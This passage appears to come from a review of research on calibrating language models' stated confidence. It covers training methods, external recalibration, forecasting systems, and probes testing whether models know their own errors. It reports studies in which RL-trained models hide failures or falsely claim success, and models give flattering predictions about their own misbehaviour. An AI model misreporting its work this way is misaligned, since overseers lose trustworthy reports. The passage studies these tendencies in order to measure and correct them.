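The third column probably overstates the advantage over recalibration, because Guo and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, which can also shift every probability down. The model was right only about a quarter of the time, so a fitted shift would probably have moved most of its wrong answers below 50%, along with many of its right ones.

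Guo and colleagues' analysis of the network's internals suggests why training works without harming the answers. Training changed the model's output almost exclusively at the digits that state its confidence, and left its internal representations nearly the same. They conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and that training taught it to express that signal. If so, training resembles prompted self-correction in using information already in the model, but is better at getting that information into the report.

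Recalibration remains useful after training. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) found that fine-tuning greatly improved calibration, that later recalibration also helped substantially, and that combining them often gave the best results. It mainly studied the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, not the confidence it states. Trained calibration also does not carry over fully to new kinds of question. On datasets from outside its training, the model trained by Damani and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.21, which is less than half the error of the correctness-trained model but seven times its own error on familiar questions. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, also found calibration on unfamiliar tasks difficult.

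Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reward what the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, so training had few low values to reinforce. When they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the combined reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve over the course of training. The finished model's AUROC on the maths tests was still higher than the original's (0.82 compared with 0.72). The trained model solved 39.1% fewer problems on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

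Their solution is to fine-tune the model beforehand so that it learns to use the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target matches the 60% success rate. The model learns its confidence from all the answers but its reasoning only from the correct ones. Fine-tuning before training with the combined reward cut the calibration error on maths from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC to 0.86. It improved both measures for all five reinforcement methods they tried.

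### Training a model to revise its answers

Models can also be trained to correct themselves. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, asked four open models to review their answers on six tests of social bias and two of general reasoning. Without special training, the review lowered every model's average score, by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B lost the most, and its score on one of the bias tests fell from 72.4 to 20.6.

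The models sometimes flagged the bias in their reasoning but usually didn't correct it. When the researchers forced a model's reasoning to begin with a stereotype, such as the idea that chief executives need to be dominant, the model then wrote something like "wait" or "but" in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases. Even in those cases, it usually rationalised the stereotype and reached a biased conclusion.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of biased and unbiased responses. The model learned to produce the unbiased response both directly and when shown the biased one and told to revise it. Further training rewarded it for keeping the sound reasoning before the bias began and changing what followed. After training, a review raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.5 points instead of lowering it.

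Training helped mainly by improving the model's first answers, which raised its average from 77.5 to 81.7. It also stopped revision from doing harm, but reviewing the answers added only 0.4. The study therefore supports training the model more strongly than adding a review step to a product.

### Disclosure that nobody rewards

The main objection to relying on training is that later training may undo good reporting. Developers often teach a model to report failures and then continue with reinforcement learning that rewards only success at the task. In the study of failure disclosure described earlier, Feng and colleagues repeated this procedure 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The task was to combine four numbers into a sum that reached a target. Every run started from a model that already admitted many of its failures.

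The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they disclosed between 26% and 90% of their failures. Average disclosure fell slightly, from 68% at the start of training to 63% at the end, with ten runs finishing above the starting level and ten below. The larger effect of training was to make disclosure unpredictable, and a developer who looked only at the solve rate would have seen little sign of this.

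Tiny differences were enough to cause the spread. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects nothing except rounding, and disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they saved a model halfway through training and resumed from that point ten times with different random samples. The ten versions disclosed between 11% and 88% of their failures.

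Supporters of training can reply that the experiment shows what happens when nobody rewards disclosure. A test with a harmless phrase supports this. When the training examples included "Thanks for the question" without any rule for its use, its frequency varied from 0% to 90% across later runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the model followed the rule perfectly to the end in 19 of 20 runs. Disclosure is harder to make consistent this way, because the model has to work out for itself whether its answer is wrong instead of reading a marker in the prompt.

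A direct reward, as in confessions, can increase disclosure if developers can define and score it. But Feng and colleagues found that once a model stops producing admissions altogether, the reward has none to reinforce. Wang and colleagues found the same limit with low confidence values.

Their own remedy, *reference anchoring*, works without scoring disclosure. It penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model's responses, but only on failed attempts in the correct format. On the arithmetic task, this cut the standard deviation of disclosure across runs from 0.189 to 0.089. Some of the reduction came from slower learning, since the standard deviation without the penalty was only 0.139 when those runs had reached the same average solve rate. Anchoring also preserves the starting model's habits, so it can't be relied on to make a secretive model candid.

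The penalty lowered the small model's solve rate on both tasks tested, by about eight points on a route-finding puzzle. Most of the stabilising effect came from holding the failed reasoning close to the original, and that reasoning is also where the model learns to do the task better. For a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the solve rate was about seven points higher with anchoring, in 19 pairs of runs on the arithmetic task. Anchoring also cut the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09 and reduced false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%. Feng and colleagues don't take this as proof that larger models can be anchored without lowering their solve rate, because the result comes from one model and one task. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families did not show the large spread in disclosure, so a developer would have to train a model several times to find out whether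 it has the problem.

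## The case for correcting the report from outside

Training can change how candidly a model reports, but developers can't always predict the result, since models from nearly identical runs differ in how much they disclose their failures. An external recalibrator adjusts the reports without changing the model. Its supporters argue that a reporting bias is by definition consistent, and therefore predictable enough to remove.

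An external recalibrator can correct the coding agent's overconfidence without any change to the agent itself. The programmer needs only past reports and their outcomes, so the method works on a commercial model whose weights are secret. It also can't make the agent's code worse, because it changes only the confidence reported with the code. The main techniques are older than large language models. John Platt published his scaling method in 1999, and Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied isotonic regression to calibration in 2002.

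### Fitting a correction

As a formula, Platt scaling turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *p*′, like this:

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*)

Here logit(*p*) is the log-odds of *p*, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts log-odds back into a probability. The slope *a* moves probabilities away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. The shift *b* raises or lowers all of them. The recalibrator uses past reports with labels to find the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most likely.

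The shift matters most for badly overconfident models. Temperature scaling uses the same formula without the shift, so it can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. Shen proves that if a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate it. This limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations of model and task in that study. Gemma3-1B, which answered a quarter of the science questions correctly, had a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

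*Isotonic regression* requires only that a higher stated confidence never leads to a lower corrected one, and finds the step function that best fits the outcomes under that rule. Suppose the agent submitted 50 patches at each of three confidence levels, and 60% worked when it stated 80%, 50% when it stated 90%, and 90% when it stated 95%. The first two success rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges those groups and corrects both 80% and 90% to 55%, their combined success rate. It corrects 95% to 90%.

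*Pinocchio* (2026) notes that this flexibility lets isotonic regression correct patterns that Platt's S-shaped curve can't fit. But in Shen's study, the merging reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression is clearly better at reducing calibration error. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested both on five open models and three sets of maths problems. In one test, each model checked its own answer, and its confidence was the probability it gave to the word "True". Platt scaling left the smaller calibration error in eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem set and isotonic regression in six, with one tie.

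A model's bias can also vary with the kind of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system that forecasts events for ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from nine sources. Its forecasts tended to be too confident on Polymarket, a prediction market, and not confident enough on DBnomics, a database of public statistics. A single shift can't correct both, so Murphy adds a separate offset δ for each source *s*:

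*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b* + δ*ₛ*)

The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so a source's correction stays close to the shared one unless evidence from many past questions supports a larger difference.

The benefit was small. Murphy scores forecasts with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests on the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points and the version with offsets added 1.80 when there were no crowd estimates to guide the forecasts. With crowd estimates, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear gain from calibration.

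### Correcting a forecaster that hedges

Reports can be too cautious as well as too confident. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several agents independently search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The estimates were too close to 50%, which the researchers suspect is a result of training on human feedback. They tried different prompts, but these were largely ineffective.

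A single forecast is poor evidence of hedging. In one example, a model was asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. It wrote that the record had stood for 14 years, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to be safe. The month included the Paris Olympics, so some caution was reasonable. Moving all the forecasts away from 50% made them more accurate overall, which is better evidence of hedging.

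For this, the Bridgewater team used Platt scaling with *a* = √3 and *b* = 0. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed √3 in 2022 for combining forecasts, and the team adopted it to avoid fitting the correction too closely to its own benchmarks. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, which converts back to 81%. A forecast of 45% has log-odds of −0.201, which become −0.348, or 41%.

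If the second event happens, the map raises the forecast's squared error from 0.30 to 0.34. The map has no information about the event itself, so it pushes every forecast further in the direction that forecast already leans. The map still improves the average score for 45% forecasts as long as those events happen closer to 41% of the time than 45%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the √3 map improved the Brier score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one had improved the score less, from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and took ten times as much computation. Most of the map's benefit came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The map hardly changes forecasts closer to 50%, and correct forecasts near 0% or 100% have little error left to remove.

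Alur and colleagues also fitted maps to data. In the table, "same benchmark" means they predicted each question with a map fitted on the other questions, and "other benchmark" means they fitted the map on an earlier set of forecasting questions. Lower scores are better, and the uncorrected score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
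|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Every map improved the score, including those fitted on other questions. When fitted on the other benchmark, the Platt map kept about half its benefit, but isotonic regression lost nearly all of its. Isotonic regression fits a step function with many levels, which can follow the peculiarities of its data more closely than the Platt map can with two parameters. The fixed √3 map did almost as well as the best fitted map without using any labels from the benchmark, but it failed in a later test.

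The correction also improves human forecasts. ForecastBench includes predictions from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who scored 0.1110 on these questions. The slope that most improved their predictions was 1.72, almost exactly √3, so they had been hedging too. Bridgewater's system still scored better than the superforecasters after the researchers applied that slope to their predictions. The system's own best slope was 2.27, which suggests that it hedged more than they did.

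### What a map cannot separate

Mapping the coding agent's 90% to 70% lowers its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Now suppose that the agent found every file it needed for half of its patches, and 95% of those work, while it had to guess at something for the other half, and 45% of those work. The overall success rate is still 70%, so the map returns 70% for every patch and the score stays at 0.21.

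A corrector that could tell the groups apart would state 95% for one and 45% for the other. Stating the true probability *q* gives an average Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0475 for the first group, 0.2475 for the second, and 0.1475 overall.

The original score of 0.25 is therefore the sum of three parts. The bias contributes 0.04, the square of the gap between 90% and 70%. Treating the two groups alike contributes 0.0625, the square of 0.25, because each group's success rate is 25 points from the average. The remaining 0.1475 comes from uncertainty about patches within each group. Recalibration removes only the 0.04 due to bias.

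A longer record would not help, because the agent states 90% for both groups. Even when its reports vary, a strictly increasing map can't change their ranking or their AUROC. Platt scaling is such a map whenever *a* is positive, because logit and σ are strictly increasing, and so is multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

In Shen's August 2026 study, the fitted slope was positive in all 22 combinations, so Platt scaling never changed the ranking. Calibration error fell in 21 of them. It rose from 0.023 to 0.033 for Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, where the model was already well calibrated.

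A recalibration map with a negative fitted slope reverses the ranking of the model's reports. Ma and colleagues obtained a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B on one set of easy maths problems. The model answered 94% of those problems correctly, which left few errors from which to estimate a slope. A developer should check the slope's sign before using a map.

When a model's confidence reports carry little information, a good external recalibrator converts them all to nearly the same number. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked models to rate texts for qualities such as politeness and to state their confidence that each rating was close to a human one. They then fitted Platt scaling on 1,000 labelled texts per dataset. Averaged over nine datasets, GPT-5-mini's calibration error fell from 0.533 to 0.031 and its Brier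 score from 0.485 to 0.157. The corrected values clustered near the model's overall success rate.

The researchers call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the differences between reports, but their own scores don't support that preference. Temperature scaling left GPT-5-mini with a Brier score of 0.249, about what it would have got by stating 50% every time. A Platt map with a positive slope also preserves the ranking, and bunching is the right result if the original numbers did little to distinguish correct ratings from incorrect ones. Bunching can still be inconvenient, because a researcher who wants only ratings with at least 90% confidence may have none left.

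Filtering by a model's raw confidence can make an estimate worse. In the same study, GPT-5-nano rated sentences from Federal Reserve minutes by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how strongly the policy stance was related to inflation. Human labels gave a coefficient of 0.0855, and the model's ratings gave 0.0477. Keeping only the ratings with confidence above 90% lowered the estimate to 0.0261, even further from the human one. Recalibration could change which sentences passed the cutoff, but their ranking by confidence would stay the same.

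Information from outside the report can change that order. If the log shows which patches involved a guess, the programmer can fit a separate offset for each group. With the slope at 1, adding 0.75 to the log-odds raises 90% to 95% for patches without a guess, and subtracting 2.40 lowers it to 45% for patches with one. This reaches the Brier score of 0.1475 and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.80. *Pinocchio* includes a simple recalibrator of this kind, which uses response length and stated confidence. Other outside models predict correctness from the content of the answer.

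### Rewriting hedging words

Many reports express confidence in words. The agent may write that a patch "should" fix the crash, and the programmer has to guess how sure the agent is. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked five people to rate how confident various sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They rated a sentence that began "If I recall correctly" and contained "might" between 45 and 65, and one that began "I'm positive" between 85 and 95. A statement with no hedge averaged 78, so a model that leaves out hedging words still conveys a level of confidence.

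A recalibrator can correct such reports by replacing one phrase with another. If answers containing "very likely" have been right 60% of the time, it can substitute a phrase that readers take to mean about 60%. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) presents a method that learns which phrases to substitute. It treats each phrase as a distribution of probabilities because readers interpret the same phrase differently. When the researchers converted the phrases back to single numbers, the method was competitive with Platt scaling.

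Hedges can also interact with the rest of the sentence, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) corrects whole answers. Three small language models each read an answer three times and rate how confident it sounds each time. The system averages the nine ratings and measures how much they disagree. A Platt map fitted on earlier labelled answers corrects the average but leaves the disagreement unchanged. The system then picks the five hedging expressions closest to the corrected value from a prepared list, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

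Suppose readers take "This patch fixes the crash" to mean a 90% chance that it does, and the map returns 70%. The system might change the sentence to "This patch probably fixes the crash". The programmer now gets a fair impression of the agent's record but still doesn't learn about the missing configuration file.

Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five open models and three sets of questions, fitting the map on 30% of each set and testing it on the rest. Calibration error, measured from how confident the rewritten answers sounded, fell by 38% to 43% on average. It fell by 45% to 59% when the system ignored the original wording and estimated confidence from how often 20 sampled answers agreed. A map fitted to the wording of answers in one question set also reduced the error on the other two sets by 12% to 47%.

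The system was better calibrated than a model that was only told to express its uncertainty. This supports the outside approach because, unlike a prompt, a map specifies how far to adjust. But the test may favour the system, since the same three models rated both the original and the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues checked those models against human ratings, but people may still read the rewritten answers differently.

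### Labels, a stable bias and similar cases

A recalibrator needs labels, though often not many. Suppose the agent always states 90%, its true success rate is 70%, and the programmer replaces the 90% with the success rate among *n* past patches. That observed rate will differ from 70% by chance, which raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.21 + 0.21/*n*. With six past patches, the expected score is 0.245, slightly better than the agent's 0.25. With a hundred, it is 0.212. A small record is enough here because the bias is large and there is only one number to estimate.

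Real reports vary more, but correcting them still takes few labelled examples. Ma and colleagues found that 50 improved calibration substantially. Hard problems needed fewer labels than easy ones, because overconfidence shows up in errors. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of the problems in one set and 35% in a harder one, so a random sample of 50 would contain about nine errors from the first and 32 from the second. The researchers suggest including more errors in the sample. The fit then has to adjust for this, or the map will reflect a success rate that is too low.

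Human labels make a large difference to recalibration. Wang, Deng and Yang also tried a method without them. They trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to reproduce GPT-5-nano's ratings in a way that reflected its stated confidence, then used BERT's own probabilities. This reduced calibration error from 0.403 to 0.228, while Platt scaling with human labels reduced it to 0.023 for the same model and datasets.

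The labels used to fit a recalibrator also have to be right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that automatic scoring had marked "Hazell" wrong because the answer key gave "James Hazell". In another case, the answer key itself was wrong. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. When a right answer is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident, so a recalibrator fitted on these labels would lower confidence that was justified.

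Some labels take a long time or a lot of work to obtain. A forecaster has to wait for the outcome. A programmer can label a patch by running tests, if the tests are good, but someone has to compare a summary with the log to find out whether it left something out.

The method also depends on the bias staying the same. Suppose an update makes the agent well calibrated, so that the claims it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Its Brier score on those claims would be 0.09 without correction, but the old map would turn 90% into 70% and worsen the score to 0.13. The programmer therefore has to keep collecting outcomes after fitting the map.

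Finally, the past cases have to resemble the new ones. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama's answers on the easier maths problems and applied it to the harder ones, where it cut calibration error by 0.209. But a regression fitted on the harder problems raised the error on the easier ones by 0.189, and one fitted to another model's answers, Qwen3-4B's, on the easier problems raised Llama's error on those same problems by 0.458.

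Shen also found that the model mattered more than the task. On the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling was workable, using a single temperature for all of them left an average calibration error of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each task reduced the error only to 0.155, but using one for each combination reduced it to 0.072.

Even data from the same benchmark can differ too much for a correction fitted on one part to work on another. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set separate confidence thresholds for African languages, aiming for a guarantee that would hold 90% of the time, and found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough. But when the researchers fitted the thresholds on one benchmark's official development data and tested them on its official test data, the guarantee held only 79.8% of the time for Moroccan Arabic. When they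 mixed the same data and split it at random, the guarantee held 90% of the time.

Splitting the record into narrower groups makes the cases in each group more alike but leaves fewer labels in each. Murphy's penalty on the offsets is a compromise, since it bases a small group's correction partly on the overall record. For a one-off job, such as moving a company's only customer database to a new system, there may be no group of similar cases. The programmer could apply the map fitted on ordinary bug fixes, but would have to assume that the agent is overconfident by the same amount on a job it has never done before.

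## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outsider does?

On a one-off job such as the database move, the agent might have better evidence of its own errors than a map fitted on other jobs can provide. When it guesses at a setting, its internal state may differ from when it is sure, and it could report that difference even if nobody had ever graded a similar job.

Much of the disagreement about self-correction depends on whether models have *privileged access* to their own errors, meaning information that the model can use and an equally capable outsider cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. If models have such access, self-correction has an advantage that an equally capable outsider can't match. If they don't, whoever has the better record of the model's past work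 can correct it better. That will usually be an outsider, since a model rarely sees its own record.

The failed search for the configuration file isn't privileged in this sense, because anyone who reads the agent's log can see it. A model can also be right about itself without privileged knowledge. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Song and colleagues then found that the model's answer depended on the style of its text. After writing a "crazy" sentence on request, it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than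 they predict other models'. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with an outsider who has the same evidence.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on two open models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models had answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own answers were right, and separately to predict whether the other model's were. The predictor saw both the question and the answer in one version, and only the question in the other. The table gives the AUROC of each combination.

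| Predictor | Model it predicts | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.788 | 0.747 |

With the answers shown, Qwen was much better than Llama at spotting Llama's mistakes. Qwen scores higher on the exam (83.5% to 78.3%), so it more often has the correct answer to compare against. Hiding the answers removed most of that advantage. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

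The figures are consistent with a model having a small amount of self-knowledge. With the answers hidden, Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting Qwen but by only 0.006 at predicting Llama. The pattern was similar in a smaller pair of models, where Llama3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 0.025 at predicting Llama and by 0.007 at predicting Qwen. The test used about 3,500 questions, so differences of this size could be chance.

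The researchers also compared five small models that had not been trained for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, but it did worse on itself (0.794) than on any of the others. A likely reason is that a model often lacks the knowledge to catch its own mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a larger record of graded answers from eight models, each labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. They called this outside predictor a Generalized Correctness Model. They compared it with Llama3-70B's confidence in its own answers, measured as the probability Llama gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The outside model has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama, but it did better on every measure. It correctly predicted whether Llama's answers were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% for Llama, while a predictor that called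 every answer correct would have reached about 78%. Its calibration error was 0.025 against Llama's 0.200, and its AUROC was 0.849 against Llama's 0.584.

This comparison is between a trained predictor and an untrained one, so some of the gap comes from training. A fairer comparison is with a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. That version reached an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers, and the general model reached 0.867. The general model is also a version of Qwen3-8B, so its advantage must come from the other seven histories, not from using a different model as the predictor. On Phi-3-mini, which was missing from its training, the general model scored 0.876, and a predictor trained on Phi's own record scored 0.853. The general model's calibration error rose to 0.105 on a new set of trivia questions, but ordinary recalibration with 5% of the new data reduced it to 0.031.

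Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that tests of this kind can hide privileged information, because models tend to fail the same questions. In their data, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. An outsider can therefore do well by predicting its own success and using that as its prediction for the other model.

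To remove this shortcut, they scored predictions only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The predictions came from *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), in this case those produced by the question, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On two sets of trivia questions, probes using the model's own activations beat the best probe using another model's by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. They had no advantage on maths problems.

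Ashuach and colleagues attribute the difference between facts and maths to how models find their answers. Each model has memorised a slightly different set of facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem lies mostly in the problem. They did not test coding, which draws on both. The advantage on facts is real but small, and it came from an externally trained probe, so it doesn't show that the model could have reported the same thing itself.

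### Predicting a model's behaviour

A reporting bias is a tendency across many cases, so a model has to know how it usually behaves to correct one without help. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine evaluations of behaviours that included demographic bias, exploiting flaws in tests and lying under pressure. They evaluated six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models, from six companies in total. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries.

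One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects. The model predicts this rate for each exam subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and a model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0 because it predicted that it would never back down in any subject. The table shows average correlations over all models and evaluations.

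| Information given | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's own measured record | +0.19 | +0.28 (outside analyst with the same record) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

When the models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves were close to worthless. Seeing the exact test items helped, but it helped about as much when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27.

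The record also helped, but an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made significantly better use of it than the models did. Claude may just be better at reading records than the smaller models in the test. But the models did no better with their own record than with another model's. The coding agent could probably improve its estimates if it could see the tally of its past patches, but a second model with the same tally should do at least as well.

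The models may have failed to predict their own exam ability because little of it was distinctive. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam ability was specific to one model. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share was as high as 97%, and the models still predicted themselves poorly. But the models saw only the opening of each long interaction in these tests, so some of the failure may come from the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

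Models may have a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how other models behave, predictions made from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of backing down. It could also come from reading the items well, which an outsider could do too. Frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

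### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself did make its predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the ability test, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the prediction, so the models were not just giving lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

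On PropensityBench, which tests for misuse under pressure, models almost always responded with denials when asked about a named model, but their answers varied with the situation when they were asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend the general question where nobody can measure the behaviour directly. A programmer could ask an agent how often capable coding agents leave obstacles out of their summaries, rather than how often it does so itself. The answer would probably be less biased, but it would contain nothing specific to that agent.

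### Training a model on its own record

A developer might try to supply the missing self-knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a record of its behaviour. Suppose the coding agent leaves obstacles out of 40% of its summaries, and the developer trains it to state that rate. The training changes the same weights that produce the summaries. If the examples about omissions make the agent more careful, the rate might fall to 20% while the agent still reports 40%. The developer can measure the new rate and train again, but each round may change the behaviour again, so the report becomes accurate only if the stated and actual rates converge.

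Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and they encountered it when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but their behaviour changed. The learning was also narrow. Training on overall rates did not improve predictions from the exact items, nor did training on single prompts improve predictions of general tendencies.

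Blandfort and Pawar suggest that predicting a response to one prompt works differently from predicting average behaviour over thousands. A model computes its response to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training can teach it to report on that computation. It doesn't compute its average behaviour when it processes a prompt, so it can only memorise that figure. Confessions avoid this problem because each one concerns a single answer that the model has already given.

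### Conflicting evidence on single answers

If this explanation is right, privileged access is more likely to show up in predictions about single answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that it does. The researchers added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions, then trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what, much like the postcode test for the loan decision. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task, was right about Qwen in 58.1%.

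Without training, Qwen was right in only 8.9% of cases. The researchers chose the questions so that the hint mattered in about half of them, but the untrained model reported that it mattered in only 8.6%. So if Qwen had privileged access, it made little use of it until it was trained to.

Other studies disagree with one another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their responses, using prompts from real conversations. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones.

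The hint experiment may exaggerate how much a model can observe of its own workings. Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by working through the question, since the same weights produced the original answer, while Llama has to infer Qwen's answer. This advantage helps in predicting behaviour, and it could help a model detect that a postcode had affected its decision. It is much less useful for finding errors, because a model that repeats its own calculation will often repeat the mistake.

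### Reading confidence from activations

An outsider with access to a model's weights can look for signs of error inside it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Goodfire and Eternis trained a probe to predict whether a small forecasting model's answers would prove right. The model was overconfident at the top of its scale, where it stated about 93% confidence but was right 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence.

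The stated confidence and the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The researchers had fitted the probe on labelled outcomes, so a Platt map fitted on the same outcomes might have achieved much of the improvement without looking inside the model. On its own, this result is weak evidence that the model had knowledge it didn't express.

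Their tests on other models provide better evidence, because the probes improved discrimination, which no strictly increasing map can do. For GLM-4.5-Air, an open general-purpose model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated confidence. The probe still did better when the researchers removed cases in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning. On competition maths, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.894, while the best alternative, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, reached 0.752. These models contained information about their errors that their ordinary outputs did not express as well.

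Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to check the forecaster's stated reasons. They removed news articles from its prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. Removing an article and comparing the forecasts is still the simplest way to find out whether it mattered, and it requires no access to the weights.

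### What a model can report about its internal state

A probe can find information that the model cannot report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested both probes and the models' own reports in the same experiment. He altered the activations of eight open models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters, while they processed ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs he altered nothing, so a model that always reported a change would score no better than chance.

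None of the eight models could tell whether a run had been altered. In the larger test, which covered two of the models and 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A smaller test on all eight also found no sign that they could detect the changes. But a probe reading the same activations identified the altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on later layers made no errors on the test cases.

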